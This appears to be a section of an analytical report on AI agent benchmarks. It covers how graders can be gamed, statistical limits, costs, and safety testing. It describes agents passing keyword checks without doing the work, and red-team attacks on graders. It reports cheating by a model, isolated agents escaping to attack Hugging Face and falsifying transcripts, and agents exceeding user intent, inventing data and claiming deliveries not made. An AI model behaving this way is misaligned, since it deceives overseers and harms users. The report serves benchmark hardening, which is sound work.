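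Li and colleagues attribute all 43 rejected calls to the agents, but some may be the fault of the tasks. For example, an agent might send a parameter called "recipient" to a mail service that expects "to". That is the agent's mistake if the tool's description gave the right name. Otherwise the task is at fault, as with the SWE-bench problem whose test required a function name that appeared nowhere in its description.

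The five runs without a retry are hard to reconcile with a robustness of 100.0. Rounding could hide a few partial failures spread over many models and harnesses, but the discrepancy still needs an explanation.

The larger problem is that inspecting low scores can't reveal undeserved high ones. These might arise in another of the published tasks, which asks the agent to recover a damaged database from its "WAL journal", a record of recent changes, and report the results. A report that contains the words "WAL", "journal" and "recovery" gets 35 per cent of the marks. Another 10 per cent depends on the words "checkpoint" and "integrity". All of these words except "checkpoint" are in the request.

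An agent that just repeated the request would therefore get 40 per cent for completion, even if the LLM judge gave it nothing. The task uses no mock services, so its robustness would be 1 and its score would be

$$0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.52.$$

ClawEnvKit's default pass mark for repeated trials is 0.5, so this agent would pass without touching the database. Reading a random sample of passing runs would show how often something like this happens, and would take no more effort than the inspection Li and colleagues have already done.

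### How much information 1,040 tasks contain

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks that someone could have written, and a different sample would have given a different score. For a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Claw-Eval has 199 general and dialogue tasks, so a pass rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Ye and colleagues point out that a model's average score varies little between trials, with a median standard deviation of 1.2 points on the general tasks. But each trial repeats the same tasks, so this figure measures only the randomness in the agent's behaviour, not how its score would change with different tasks.

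Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that one is better. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 140 of the 199 tasks in all three trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 135. Because both attempted the same tasks, the comparison is more precise than it would seem from their separate margins of error, but a five-task lead could easily disappear on a new set of tasks.

With 1,040 independent tasks, the margin at the same pass rate would fall to 2.8 points. Auto-ClawEval's tasks are not independent, however. Li and colleagues generated ten for each of 104 Claw-Eval tasks, all using the same services as the original. An agent that struggles with the calendar service in one of them will probably struggle in some of the others too. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

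$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks in each group and $\rho$ measures how strongly results within a group go together. If $\rho$ is 0, the ten variants are as informative as ten unrelated tasks. If it is 1, an agent gets the same result on all ten, and nine of them add nothing.

| ρ | Effective number of tasks | Margin at a 70% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,040 | ±2.8 points |
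| 0.1 | 547 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.5 | 189 | ±6.5 points |
| 1 | 104 | ±8.8 points |

If the correlation were 0.5, the 1,040 generated tasks would be about as informative as Claw-Eval's 199. This value is illustrative because Li and colleagues don't report the correlation, but their results suggest it is well above zero. With the OpenClaw harness, the average score was 15 per cent on tasks with one combination of services and 94 per cent on tasks with another. Anyone with the results for individual tasks could calculate the correlation. Generating one task for each of 1,040 different scenarios would avoid much of the problem.

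Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they used generated tasks for training. With the same number of training runs, a model learned more from tasks drawn from many collections of files than from tasks that reused a few collections. Training and measurement are different problems, but new situations seem to be more useful than variations on old ones for both.

Li and colleagues also claim that the small version of their benchmark can replace the full one, since scores on the two differ by less than 2 per cent for every model and harness. Their own results contradict this in at least six of 17 cases:

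| Model or harness | Full version | Small version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6 | 51.4 | +7.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.4 | 44.9 | −4.5 |
| NanoClaw | 63.7 | 67.8 | +4.1 |
| PicoClaw | 53.2 | 50.0 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8 | 56.5 | −2.3 |
| ZeroClaw | 57.1 | 54.9 | −2.2 |

The two MiniMax results may be due to a clerical error. M2.7's completion on the small version (35.7 per cent) is almost identical to M2.5's on the full version (35.5), and M2.5's on the small version is close to M2.7's on the full version (45.0 and 43.8). If someone swapped the two models' results for the small version, the true differences would be 1.3 and 2.0 points. A swap would not explain the other four exceptions.

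None of these four is alarming. If the scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 104 tasks has a margin of error of about 6 points, so differences of 2 to 4 points are expected. The small version can detect a 15-point difference between two harnesses, but not a 3-point one.

### What a task costs

The 80 dollars that Li and colleagues spent on model fees works out at just under 8 cents per task. They credit their estimate of two hours for a human-written task to Ye and colleagues. They state the ratio of 13,800 in their summary but don't derive it or give an hourly wage. The wage that would produce it is

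$$\frac{13{,}800 \times \$80}{1{,}040 \times 2\ \text{hours}} \approx \$531\ \text{per hour}.$$

Few task writers earn that much. At 50 dollars an hour, a human-written task would cost 100 dollars and the cost ratio would be 1,300. The ratio of working times is about 116.

But two hours may be too low. Claw-Eval's procedure includes building an environment, writing a grader, getting a second author's review and doing pilot runs. If all this took ten hours per task at 106 dollars an hour, the ratio of 13,800 would be about right. So the ratio is possible, but the published figures don't support it.

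The 80 dollars also leaves out earlier human work on the pipeline and on the mock services borrowed from Claw-Eval. This work comes to less per task as the number of tasks grows, but a company that wanted to test an agent on its own unusual software would have to repeat some of it.

Even with a ratio of 1,300, writing tasks would no longer be the main expense. Li and colleagues estimate that running Claude Opus once through all 1,040 tasks costs between 100 and 300 dollars, which is more than it cost to generate them. If a reviewer paid 50 dollars an hour spent ten minutes on each task, checking the full set would take 173 hours and cost about 8,700 dollars, over a hundred times the cost of generating the tasks. At roughly 8.40 dollars per task, that is still about a twelfth of the cost of two hours of writing. Having models write tasks and people check them looks like good value, provided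 that ten minutes is enough to find the faults.

### The length of generated tasks

Li and colleagues designed their tasks so that an agent can finish each one within 20 rounds of tool calls, and they stopped any run after five minutes. Many of the tasks seem to need far fewer rounds. In the to-do list task, the workspace contains seven records, and an agent could get all of them with one call and then write its report. Li and colleagues regard ten or more calls as a sign of high effort. The human-written tasks in Toolathlon take about 20 rounds on average.

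Auto-ClawEval is therefore a poor guide to performance on long-horizon work. A model that scores well on it may still lose track of a job that takes two hours. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their generation pipeline nor their scoring is ready for such tasks on a large scale.

The limit comes from ClawEnvKit's design and doesn't apply to all generated tasks. In the successful runs that Zhou and colleagues collected on WorkBorne's tasks, the agent took 37.5 turns on average, and more than half of the runs exceeded 30. A turn in one harness isn't exactly the same as a round in another, but the difference in length is large.

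Adding more files doesn't seem to make a task longer. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of their three pipelines, the input-only workspaces had 26 times as many files as the instruction-first ones, but the average run grew only from 25.9 to 27.8 turns. WorkBorne runs averaged 44.5 turns. The kind of result the agent had to produce mattered more. Tasks that started from one document and used another as the model for the result took a median of 29 turns, while tasks that went from one code project to another took 43. Among these code tasks, moving a feature from one project into the other took 47 turns, and imitating the other project's structure took 34.

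These differences leave most of the variation in the length of runs unexplained. Zhou and colleagues measured each factor with a correlation ratio, whose square is the share of the variation that the factor accounts for. The number of files had a ratio of 0.015, so it accounted for almost none of the variation. The combination of starting files and intended result had the highest ratio, 0.314, but accounted for only about 10 per cent.

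A long run can consist of simple, repetitive steps. The experts rated the complexity of WorkBorne's tasks at 4.21, which suggests that the tasks are long at least partly because they are difficult. It would be useful to have the same experts rate long human-written tasks, such as Toolathlon's.

### A fairer comparison

Researchers could run a better test with tasks that already exist. Each task in Auto-ClawEval-Mini uses the same services as one of the 104 Claw-Eval tasks, so the tasks can be compared in pairs. Experts could do both tasks in each pair without knowing which was generated, and researchers could then count how often each grader rejected a correct answer or accepted a wrong one. In Claw-Eval's own audit, 5.6 per cent of the rubrics didn't match the ability the author wanted to test. If 15 per cent of the generated rubrics had this fault, a comparison of 104 pairs would have a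 slightly better than even chance of detecting the difference.

Li and colleagues have so far shown that a pipeline can produce well-formed and readable tasks very cheaply, and that these tasks separate a handful of models about as widely as Claw-Eval does. They have not shown that the graders are equally sound. This may not matter much for the use they recommend, checking an agent automatically after every change, because a faulty grader will often make the same error on the old and new versions. A company choosing between two models whose scores are a few points apart has more reason to worry, and should have people check the tasks on which the models' results differ.

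## How each approach guards against gaming

An agent can earn a high score without doing what the testers wanted to measure. Researchers call this gaming, and it doesn't require intent to cheat. An agent that writes a vague report may happen to use the words a grader looks for. Agents can also search for a test's weaknesses deliberately, and in 2026 one of the strongest models did so often enough to make its results hard to interpret.

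### Four ways to get an undeserved score

The sales report from the first section illustrates the main forms of gaming. The agent could claim to have emailed the report to the manager when it had sent nothing. It could pass a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify, for example by saving an empty file called sales_report.csv when the grader checks only the filename. It could find the grader's expected total on the machine during the run and copy it. Or its developers could have trained it on the test, so that it could give the right total before opening any files.

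| Form of gaming | Main guards | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming work not done | Audit logs kept by the services, a snapshot of the final workspace | Claims about work that leaves no trace in either |
| Satisfying the check but not its purpose | Checks on the content of the result, fixed rules for hard constraints, trial attacks on the grader | Shortcuts that nobody thought of |
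| Obtaining the answers | Keeping graders and reference answers out of the sandbox until the run ends | Answers in other places the agent can reach |
| Having trained on the test | Private tasks, freshly generated tasks | Habits that suit the task writer's style |

A guard against one form of gaming may do nothing about another. Ye and colleagues accept that developers may optimise future models for Claw-Eval, and they expect its records and safety rules to help detect shortcuts. These checks will expose an agent that only claims to have sent an email. But an agent trained on the task does send the email and produce the right file, so its log and snapshot look the same as those of an agent that worked out how to do the task itself.

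### Keeping records out of the agent's reach

In Claw-Eval, the mock services run outside the sandbox, and the agent can reach them only through the task's tools. The trace, which records the agent's actions, is also kept outside, and each run starts in a fresh container (an isolated environment for running software). As long as the sandbox is secure, the agent can't edit the trace or read the expected answers.

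ClawEnvKit also grades from the services' own logs, but it separates the agent from the grader less strictly. Its mock services run in the same container as the agent, and that container also holds the task file, which includes both the instruction and the scoring rules. The file is read-only, so the agent cannot change the rules. But unless something else hides the file, an agent with a command line could look up which words earn marks. Moving the services and the scoring rules to a separate container would remove this risk.

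An audit log also helps only when the agent works through a service. Roughly a quarter of ClawEnvKit tasks use no mock service, so their log is empty and the LLM judge has to rely on the agent's own closing message. Giving the judge the final files as well would fix much of this problem.

Fixed rules work well for hard constraints, because a rule against deleting records produces the same result every time, and an agent can't change that result through persuasion. But a rule covers only the actions it lists. In ClawEnvKit's to-do list task from the previous section, for example, Li and colleagues state that the agent must not modify any data, but the safety rule forbids only deleting a task. If the agent can also update tasks, it could mark them all as completed and keep its full safety score. Comparing the list's seven records before and after the run would catch any change, whichever tool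 the agent used.

### What an LLM judge misses without the logs

Audit logs and fixed rules take work to build, so Ye and colleagues tested whether a language model could grade the runs without them. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the grader's full source code. They withheld only the audit logs and the snapshots.

Claw-Eval's usual grader combines fixed rules with a judge. Across five models and more than 2,000 runs, it detected 27 safety violations and 118 robustness failures. The judge alone missed 12 of the violations (44 per cent) and 15 of the failures (13 per cent). Ye and colleagues suggest that the judge did better on robustness because a failed tool call usually leaves a visible error code in the transcript.

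The 44 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 27 violations. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 63 per cent, and the interval for the robustness failures runs from about 8 to 20 per cent. Both intervals treat the cases as independent, but several models attempted the same tasks and may have broken the same rules, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even so, a judge that misses more than a quarter of known violations isn't good enough to enforce a safety rule.

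The judge and the usual grader disagreed on 27 cases, 12 about safety and 15 about robustness. To find out which was right, Ye and colleagues had two people review each case independently, with access to the trace, logs and snapshots but without knowing which method had reported a problem. The reviewers sided with the usual grader in all 12 safety cases and 13 of the robustness cases, and with the judge in one robustness case. The remaining robustness case matched neither, which is odd for a yes-or-no question, and Ye and colleagues don't explain it.

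The review makes it very likely that the judge's misses were real, but it doesn't show why they happened, because the two methods differed both in the evidence they had and in how they used it. Ye and colleagues emphasise the missing logs and snapshots. But they also say that the usual grader finds safety violations by matching the details of tool calls, and the judge could see every tool call in the transcript. The judge was also given the rule, and sometimes explained away the agent's actions. The causes could be separated by running one test in which the judge also gets the logs, and another in which fixed rules are applied to the transcript alone. If the rules still caught nearly everything, the main lesson would be to use code for hard constraints, and the extra records would matter less than Ye and colleagues suggest.

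The reviewers also checked 100 control cases on which both methods had agreed. They confirmed 47 of the 50 reported problems and 48 of the 50 clean verdicts. The two wrong clean verdicts show that the usual grader also misses problems. If 4 per cent of all the clean verdicts were wrong, both methods would have missed about 75 problems across 2,000 runs, compared with the 145 that the usual grader found. The controls weren't a random sample, so the true number could be very different. The 44 per cent is a share of only the violations that Claw-Eval detected, so the judge's share of all violations could be higher or lower.

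Ye and colleagues report that LLM judges did much better in their usual role in Claw-Eval, which is scoring open-ended qualities such as clear writing. On 300 sampled rubric items, the judges gave exactly the same score as human reviewers 95 per cent of the time.

The two findings are compatible, because a judge can agree with human reviewers on most runs and still miss rare violations. If 27 of 2,000 runs contain a violation, a judge that called every run safe would be right almost 99 per cent of the time but miss all 27 violations. The 95 per cent agreement was also measured on ordinary runs. An agent that had learned what impresses the judge would produce more of the work that the judge overrates, and agreement with human reviewers would fall.

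A smaller concern is that Claude Opus 4.6 plays the client in the dialogue tasks and also judges the results, including its own, and it had the highest Pass^3 on these tasks. It agreed with people on 94 per cent of dialogue items, which makes a large bias unlikely, but Ye and colleagues don't report whether the disagreements favoured Opus. Having another company's model judge a sample of the dialogues would be an easy way to check.

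### Two generated tasks that reward very little work

The scores below for a lazy agent are calculated from the scoring weights that Li and colleagues published for ClawEnvKit's example tasks. Li and colleagues did not measure these scores.

In the to-do list task, suppose the agent does nothing at all. It deletes no task, so its safety is 1. It makes no tool calls, so none of them can fail, and its robustness is 1 by default. It also earns the 10 per cent of completion that goes to any report without the word "deleted". Even if the judge gives it nothing, its score is

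$$1 \times (0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 1) = 0.28.$$

That is well below the default pass mark of 0.5, but an agent can pass by doing little more. Suppose the project manager asked for a concise status report, and the agent calls the service once and pastes the raw records into its reply. The call earns 15 per cent of completion. If the records contain the expected words, such as "blocker" and "urgent", the two checks for required words earn another 30 per cent. With the 10 per cent for avoiding "deleted", completion is 0.55 and the score is 0.64.

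The database task is even easier to pass. An agent could score 0.52 by repeating the request, as the previous section showed. If it also includes the word "checkpoint" and creates an empty file with the expected name, it gets all the marks that don't depend on the judge. These make up half of the completion score, so the total is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 = 0.60. ClawEnvKit also gives a neutral 0.5 whenever the call to the judge fails for technical reasons, so a failed call would raise the total to 0.80.

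| What the agent does | Judge's score | Completion | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| To-do list: nothing | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| To-do list: pastes the raw records | 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Database: uses the right words and creates an empty file | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Database: the same, but the judge's call fails | 0.5 by default | 0.75 | 0.80 |

An agent that invented a convincing account of the recovery could score even higher. The judge has no log to check the account against, so if it accepted the account, the agent would get full marks with an empty file.

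The task in the published example may also be impossible to complete. The workspace contains a single text file with instructions and details about the database, and the description doesn't list a damaged database or a journal to recover it from. An honest agent might have to report that there was nothing to recover, and could score lower than one that made up a result.

A better version of the database task would start with a real damaged database whose contents the testers know. After the run, a short program would open the recovered file, count the records and compare a few of them with the originals. ClawEnvKit can already run a command as a check, so this wouldn't require a new grading system. The agent would get no credit for the words in its message, although the grader could check that the reported number of records matches the file.

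The testers know the status and priority of all seven tasks in the to-do list, so the request could ask for a table as well as a written summary, and code could check each row. The judge would then only have to assess whether the summary is clear and picks out the urgent problems. The scoring should no longer give marks for avoiding the word "deleted", since the safety rule already covers deletion and the word itself is harmless.

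ClawEnvKit should also stop giving marks for robustness when no tool has failed, but the empty database file would still score 0.50 after this change. Raising the pass mark to Claw-Eval's 0.75 would help more, because only the run with the failed judge call would then pass.

Two dummy agents, one that does nothing and one that repeats the request, could find many of these faults automatically. ClawGym does something similar by trying each grader on an untouched workspace, but ClawEnvKit's validation has no such test. The dummies need no language model of their own, so running them on all 1,040 tasks would cost little beyond the judge's fees.

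### Attacking graders to find their weaknesses

Dummy agents expose only the crudest faults, so researchers have begun to use capable models to attack graders before a benchmark's users do. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without solving them. The models could see each task but not the grader's code.

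The attackers produced 4,848 runs that passed. An LLM judge classified 3,632 of them as gaming and the rest as real solutions. The gaming runs exposed 323 tasks, 16 per cent of the total, that an agent could pass without doing the work. The researchers checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. Many of the tasks had several independent weaknesses, so repairing one left others open.

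*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) later gave a higher count of exploitable tasks, 409 of 1,860, or 22 per cent. The difference is greatest for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, where the count went from 13 to 47 out of 89. Both works report 3,632 gaming runs, which suggests that they counted the same runs in different ways. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates among overlapping benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. Until someone reconciles the counts, the safest estimate is that attackers could game roughly a sixth to a fifth of the tasks, and the figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 remains unsettled.

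*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Its tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its flaws, and build a program that gets the highest possible score without solving any tasks. BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks. It found 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight classes. Some flaws come from poor separation between the agent and the grader, such as a shared environment or reference answers the agent can access. Others come from the scoring, such as checks that only look for certain words, a weakness the ClawEnvKit examples above share.

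These studies measure what a determined attacker can do, not how often an ordinary agent will game a test. BenchJack could read each benchmark's code to look for flaws, but its attacks could use only the information and actions available to a tested agent. The results do show that having humans write a benchmark does little to prevent gaming. According to Zhong and colleagues, graders for such benchmarks are typically written by hand and easy to break.

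Both groups also used models to repair the graders. In Zhong and colleagues' method, one agent attacks the grader, a second changes it to block the attack, and a third tries to solve the task honestly. The pipeline keeps the change only if the honest attempt still passes, and then the attacks start again. The honest attempt is necessary because the easiest way to stop cheating is to make the grader reject almost everything. In one experiment, the researchers saved money by checking repairs against a single reference solution, and some repairs also blocked a legitimate technique that this solution didn't use.

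The repairs worked much better on KernelBench than on Terminal-Bench. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics processors, and every task uses the same grading program. Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 76 per cent of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate fell from 39 to 17 per cent. When the researchers told the attacker about known weaknesses in Terminal-Bench, the repairs lowered its success rate only from 50 to 39 per cent.

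Generated benchmarks may benefit from shared grading code. ClawEnvKit has one grading engine for all 1,040 tasks, so a single repair would protect every task, while Claw-Eval has separate grading code for each. But a flaw in a shared engine also affects every task until someone finds it. Repairing the engine also wouldn't fix many of ClawEnvKit's weaknesses, which are in the words and weights that the model chose for each task.

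### Agents that cheat without being asked

The attackers in these audits cheated because they were instructed to, but agents also cheat when they are instructed to solve the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

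The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it detected cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating runs as failures can understate an agent's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Excluding them removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

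A buyer who wants to know whether an agent will do the work properly should prefer the lowest figure, because a task the agent cheated on still hasn't been done. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried has more reason to look at all three. Either way, a benchmark's score should appear next to its rate of detected cheating. METR also warns that task and prompt wording can affect how much a model cheats, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

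A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to exploit weaknesses in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

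Hiding the grader keeps the expected answers away from an agent that stays in its sandbox, but it also gives a persistent agent something to look for. It therefore needs strong isolation and monitoring that can stop a run.

Faulty tasks contributed to the incident. Many of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had a task that was unintentionally impossible, because the software they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited in the required way. Checking that a task is feasible therefore keeps scores fair and can also remove a reason to cheat.

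The incident also shows that agents can falsify a trace. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, and METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places, all on a small scale. A grader that relied only on those transcripts would have accepted as real some actions that never happened. A log kept by the service that receives a request is stronger evidence, provided the agent can't access the log. The 7 per cent is an estimate, because METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

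### Fresh tasks, secret tasks and public tasks

None of these guards helps if the model has already learned the answers. Li and colleagues call ClawEnvKit's environments "contamination-free by construction", meaning that a newly generated task can't have been in a model's training data. But the 1,040 tasks of Auto-ClawEval are now fixed and public, so later models could be trained on them. To keep the advantage, users have to keep generating new tasks with the pipeline.

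An agent can game newly generated tasks if they are scored in predictable ways. ClawEnvKit instructs the model that writes its tasks to favour checks for whether the agent called an action, whether its message contains certain words, and whether a judge likes the result. It discourages checks for exact values unless they are critical. An agent that always calls each obvious action once, repeats the key terms of the request and writes a full report would therefore gain marks on tasks it had never seen. Generating more tasks with the same instructions doesn't remove this advantage, but changing the generating model and the mixture of checks from time to time would reduce it.

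Fresh tasks also make scores harder to compare. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, two equally good agents tested on different sets of 104 tasks could score about 8 points apart by chance. Testers can avoid most of this problem by running all the agents on the same new set, then retiring it.

Claw-Eval's tasks are public, so anyone can inspect the graders and everyone can use the same 300 tasks. But developers can also tune their agents to these tasks without any training, by trying many versions of a harness and keeping the one that scores best. Given the usual variation between trials, the best of 20 equally good versions would score roughly 2 points above their true average by luck. Tuning to the peculiarities of the tasks could raise the score further.

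Researchers could use the two benchmarks together to detect tuning. They could test successive versions of an agent on both Claw-Eval's public tasks and fresh tasks that ClawEnvKit generated for the same services. If the agent kept improving on the public tasks but not on the fresh ones, tuning would be a likely explanation. This would work only if the fresh tasks had sound graders.

Secret tasks prevent both memorisation and tuning while they stay secret, and they can be reused from one test to the next. Outsiders can't inspect them, but the attackers in the audit by Zhong and colleagues found hundreds of weak tasks without seeing a grader's code. The owner of a private benchmark could let outsiders submit dummy and attacking agents without showing them the code, and publish the scores. This would miss some flaws. On one KernelBench task, 49 attempts without the code missed a weakness that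 attackers with the code exploited twice, so such attacks would supplement confidential audits, not replace them.

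## Testing for unsafe conduct

An agent can do its job honestly, earn a good score and still harm someone. It might send a contract to the wrong client or delete a folder that a colleague still needs. Researchers test whether an agent obeys stated prohibitions, whether it avoids harm that nobody thought to prohibit, and whether it misbehaves when it has a motive or an opportunity. An agent can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

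### One email task, three questions

In ClawEnvKit's reminder task, described earlier, the agent has to email each outside attendee of a week's meetings. The only safety rule is that the agent must not delete an event. Testers can check the log for a deletion to see whether the agent broke that rule.

Suppose the agent writes a single email and puts all the outside attendees in the "to" line. Every client can then see which other clients the company is meeting that week, and some of them may be competitors. The agent still passes the safety check, which covers deletion but not this disclosure. It has also looked up the events and contacts, sent an email and named the attendees in its summary, so it can earn all the marks awarded by fixed rules, which make up 60 per cent of the total.

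The task can't show how the agent behaves when tempted to misbehave, because nothing in the workspace gives it a reason to. A tester could add a reason by putting two messages in the mailbox, one in which the user's boss plans to stop using the agent if another client cancels, and one in which a client cancels. An agent that left the cancellation out of its summary would be deceiving its user, again without deleting an event.

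### Rules that get in the way of the work

An agent that only has to send reminders has no reason to break a rule against deleting events. Obedience is more informative when breaking the rule would make the job easier. Ye and colleagues therefore put most of Claw-Eval's safety rules in ordinary tasks. Some rules forbid certain communications, for example, and others forbid exposing login details. Suppose a user wants a complaint resolved but forbids any contact with the customer until a manager approves. Writing to the customer right away would be the quickest way to finish, so an agent that waits is obeying a rule that slows it down.

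The 27 Claw-Eval violations described in the previous section amount to at most 1.3 per cent of the runs, but only some of the tasks have an explicit safety rule. If one run in five involved such a rule, the violation rate in those runs would be nearly 7 per cent.

In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) focused on situations where an agent could do harm. They built mock versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive, recorded requests and responses from real accounts, and checked that the mock services responded in the same way. Of the benchmark's 44 tasks, 24 test safety. These cover leaks of confidential data, unauthorised changes to access, excessive deletion, requests from impostors, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a document or email.

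Each safety task is scored from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets 0, one that finishes the job safely can get up to 1, and one that does irreversible harm gets a negative score. The unsafe action rate is the share of runs with a negative score, and the safe completion rate is the share that score 0.8 or more. The table shows the researchers' results in the OpenClaw harness when the models had instructions for using the services and a set of general safety and work rules. The last column shows the share of runs that scored at least 0 but less than 0.8.

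| Model | Unsafe action | Safe completion | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 26% | 51% |

The unsafe action rate with full instructions ranged from 7 to 33 per cent across all four harnesses. GPT-5.4 seems the safest model, but in about half of its runs it neither did harm nor finished the job. In some of these runs it refused. In 39 runs on OpenClaw, including some on ordinary tasks, GPT-5.4 stopped after seeing a warning from the mock service that authentication was disabled. In OpenAI's own Codex harness, it saw the same warning and carried on. A quirk of the test environment may therefore have made the model look more careful than it was.

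Flash-Lite and Opus 4.6 had the same unsafe action rate, but Opus finished safely about twice as often as it did harm, while Flash-Lite finished safely only slightly more often than it did harm. An inactive agent can have a lower unsafe action rate than either. Without the instructions, the six models in OpenClaw had unsafe action rates of 0 to 4 per cent, but they completed at most 8 per cent of the ordinary tasks. Evaluations therefore need to publish the safe completion rate alongside the unsafe action rate.

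The differences between models are also uncertain, because 24 tasks are a small sample. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus runs from 8 to 40 per cent, and the one for GPT-5.4 from 0 to 15 per cent. None of the pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

In one task, the work directly conflicts with a legal review document that forbids changes to a set of contracts until the company has finished notifying its clients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never broke this rule in OpenClaw, while GLM-5 broke it in 67 per cent of its runs there. The other combinations of model and harness broke it in 15 to 56 per cent of runs.

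In Claude Code, Sonnet noticed the legal restriction but still changed all five contracts. Its general rules required it to reject instructions embedded in documents, as a defence against prompt injection, and it mistook the restriction for one of these. Testers should include legitimate restrictions as well as malicious instructions, because an agent that ignored everything it read in documents would get a perfect score on a test of prompt injection alone.

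The effect of the general rules varied between harnesses. Adding them to the instructions for the services lowered Flash-Lite's unsafe action rate from 48 to 33 per cent in Google's Gemini CLI. In OpenClaw, the model's rate rose from 18 to 23 per cent, although a difference that small could be chance.

Li, Choe and colleagues designed ClawsBench's safety tasks to elicit violations, so the resulting rates don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary use. The rates are more useful for finding which kinds of conflict an agent handles badly.

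### When an agent does too much

Some agents in ClawsBench also caused harm that no user had explicitly forbidden, by pursuing the user's goal too far. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a one-time clean-up of an inbox and created at least 23 permanent filters, which would keep sorting the user's future mail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was supposed to lock down sensitive files but also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose. GLM-5 removed a protected colleague from a Slack channel without checking whether that person was on leave.

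The researchers had planned for some overreach, with destructive over-action as one of their categories, but they found other problems only when they analysed the runs. Some agents invented data, and some posted a message to the wrong place and then reported that they had delivered it. A benchmark's designers can turn such findings into new checks, but only after someone has examined the runs.

A tester can catch unlisted harm by listing the changes an agent may make instead of the ones it may not. For the reminder task, the tester could allow one email to each of the right addresses and no other change to the mailbox, contacts or calendar. A group email or a permanent filter would then fail, even if the tester had thought of neither. Harmless extras, such as a saved draft, would fail too, so the tester could have a person review unexpected changes before treating them as violations.

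This method can detect only actions that the records capture. ClawsBench compares each service's database before and after the run, so it can detect a message sent to the wrong client but not an agent that read a confidential file without changing anything.

### Pressure from bosses, colleagues and memory

*Workerville* tests how an agent's surroundings affect its conduct. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) wrote its 210 tasks by hand and reviewed one another's work. They ran each task in 16 organisational set-ups with six models, for 20,160 runs in total. The job and its risks stay the same across set-ups, but the behaviour of the simulated boss and colleagues and the agent's long-term memory change. Each of these influences can be protective, neutral or harmful.

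A harmful boss presses for immediate progress and may tell the agent to skip an approval or disclose restricted material. Harmful colleagues present shortcuts as normal. A harmful memory contains grudges, suspicions, or earlier cases in which the agent acted before asking. LLM judges then use human-labelled examples to assess whether the agent disclosed information without authorization, carried out a destructive operation, or deliberately did poor work.

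The main finding is that agents' surroundings strongly affect their conduct. Agents disclosed information without authority in 16.5 per cent of runs when none of the three influences was harmful, 60.1 per cent when two were, and 50.3 per cent when all three were. The other two kinds of misconduct followed the same pattern.

Luo and colleagues suggest that once harmful messages dominate, another one adds little pressure and may create confusion. Alternatively, three bad influences together may look suspicious enough to make the agent more cautious. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that testing each influence separately and adding up the effects would give the wrong estimate of their combined effect.

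In Workerville, the boss is also the user who assigns the work, so much of the boss's effect could be obedience. Replacing a supportive boss with a harmful one raised unauthorised disclosure by 46.8 percentage points, but the harmful boss sometimes explicitly asks for the disclosure. An agent that complies has failed to protect the information, though it may have no inclination to misuse it. Colleagues have less authority over the agent, so their effect is easier to interpret as the agent's susceptibility to bad influence. Replacing protective colleagues with harmful ones raised disclosure by 21.4 points and destructive operations by 47.5 points.

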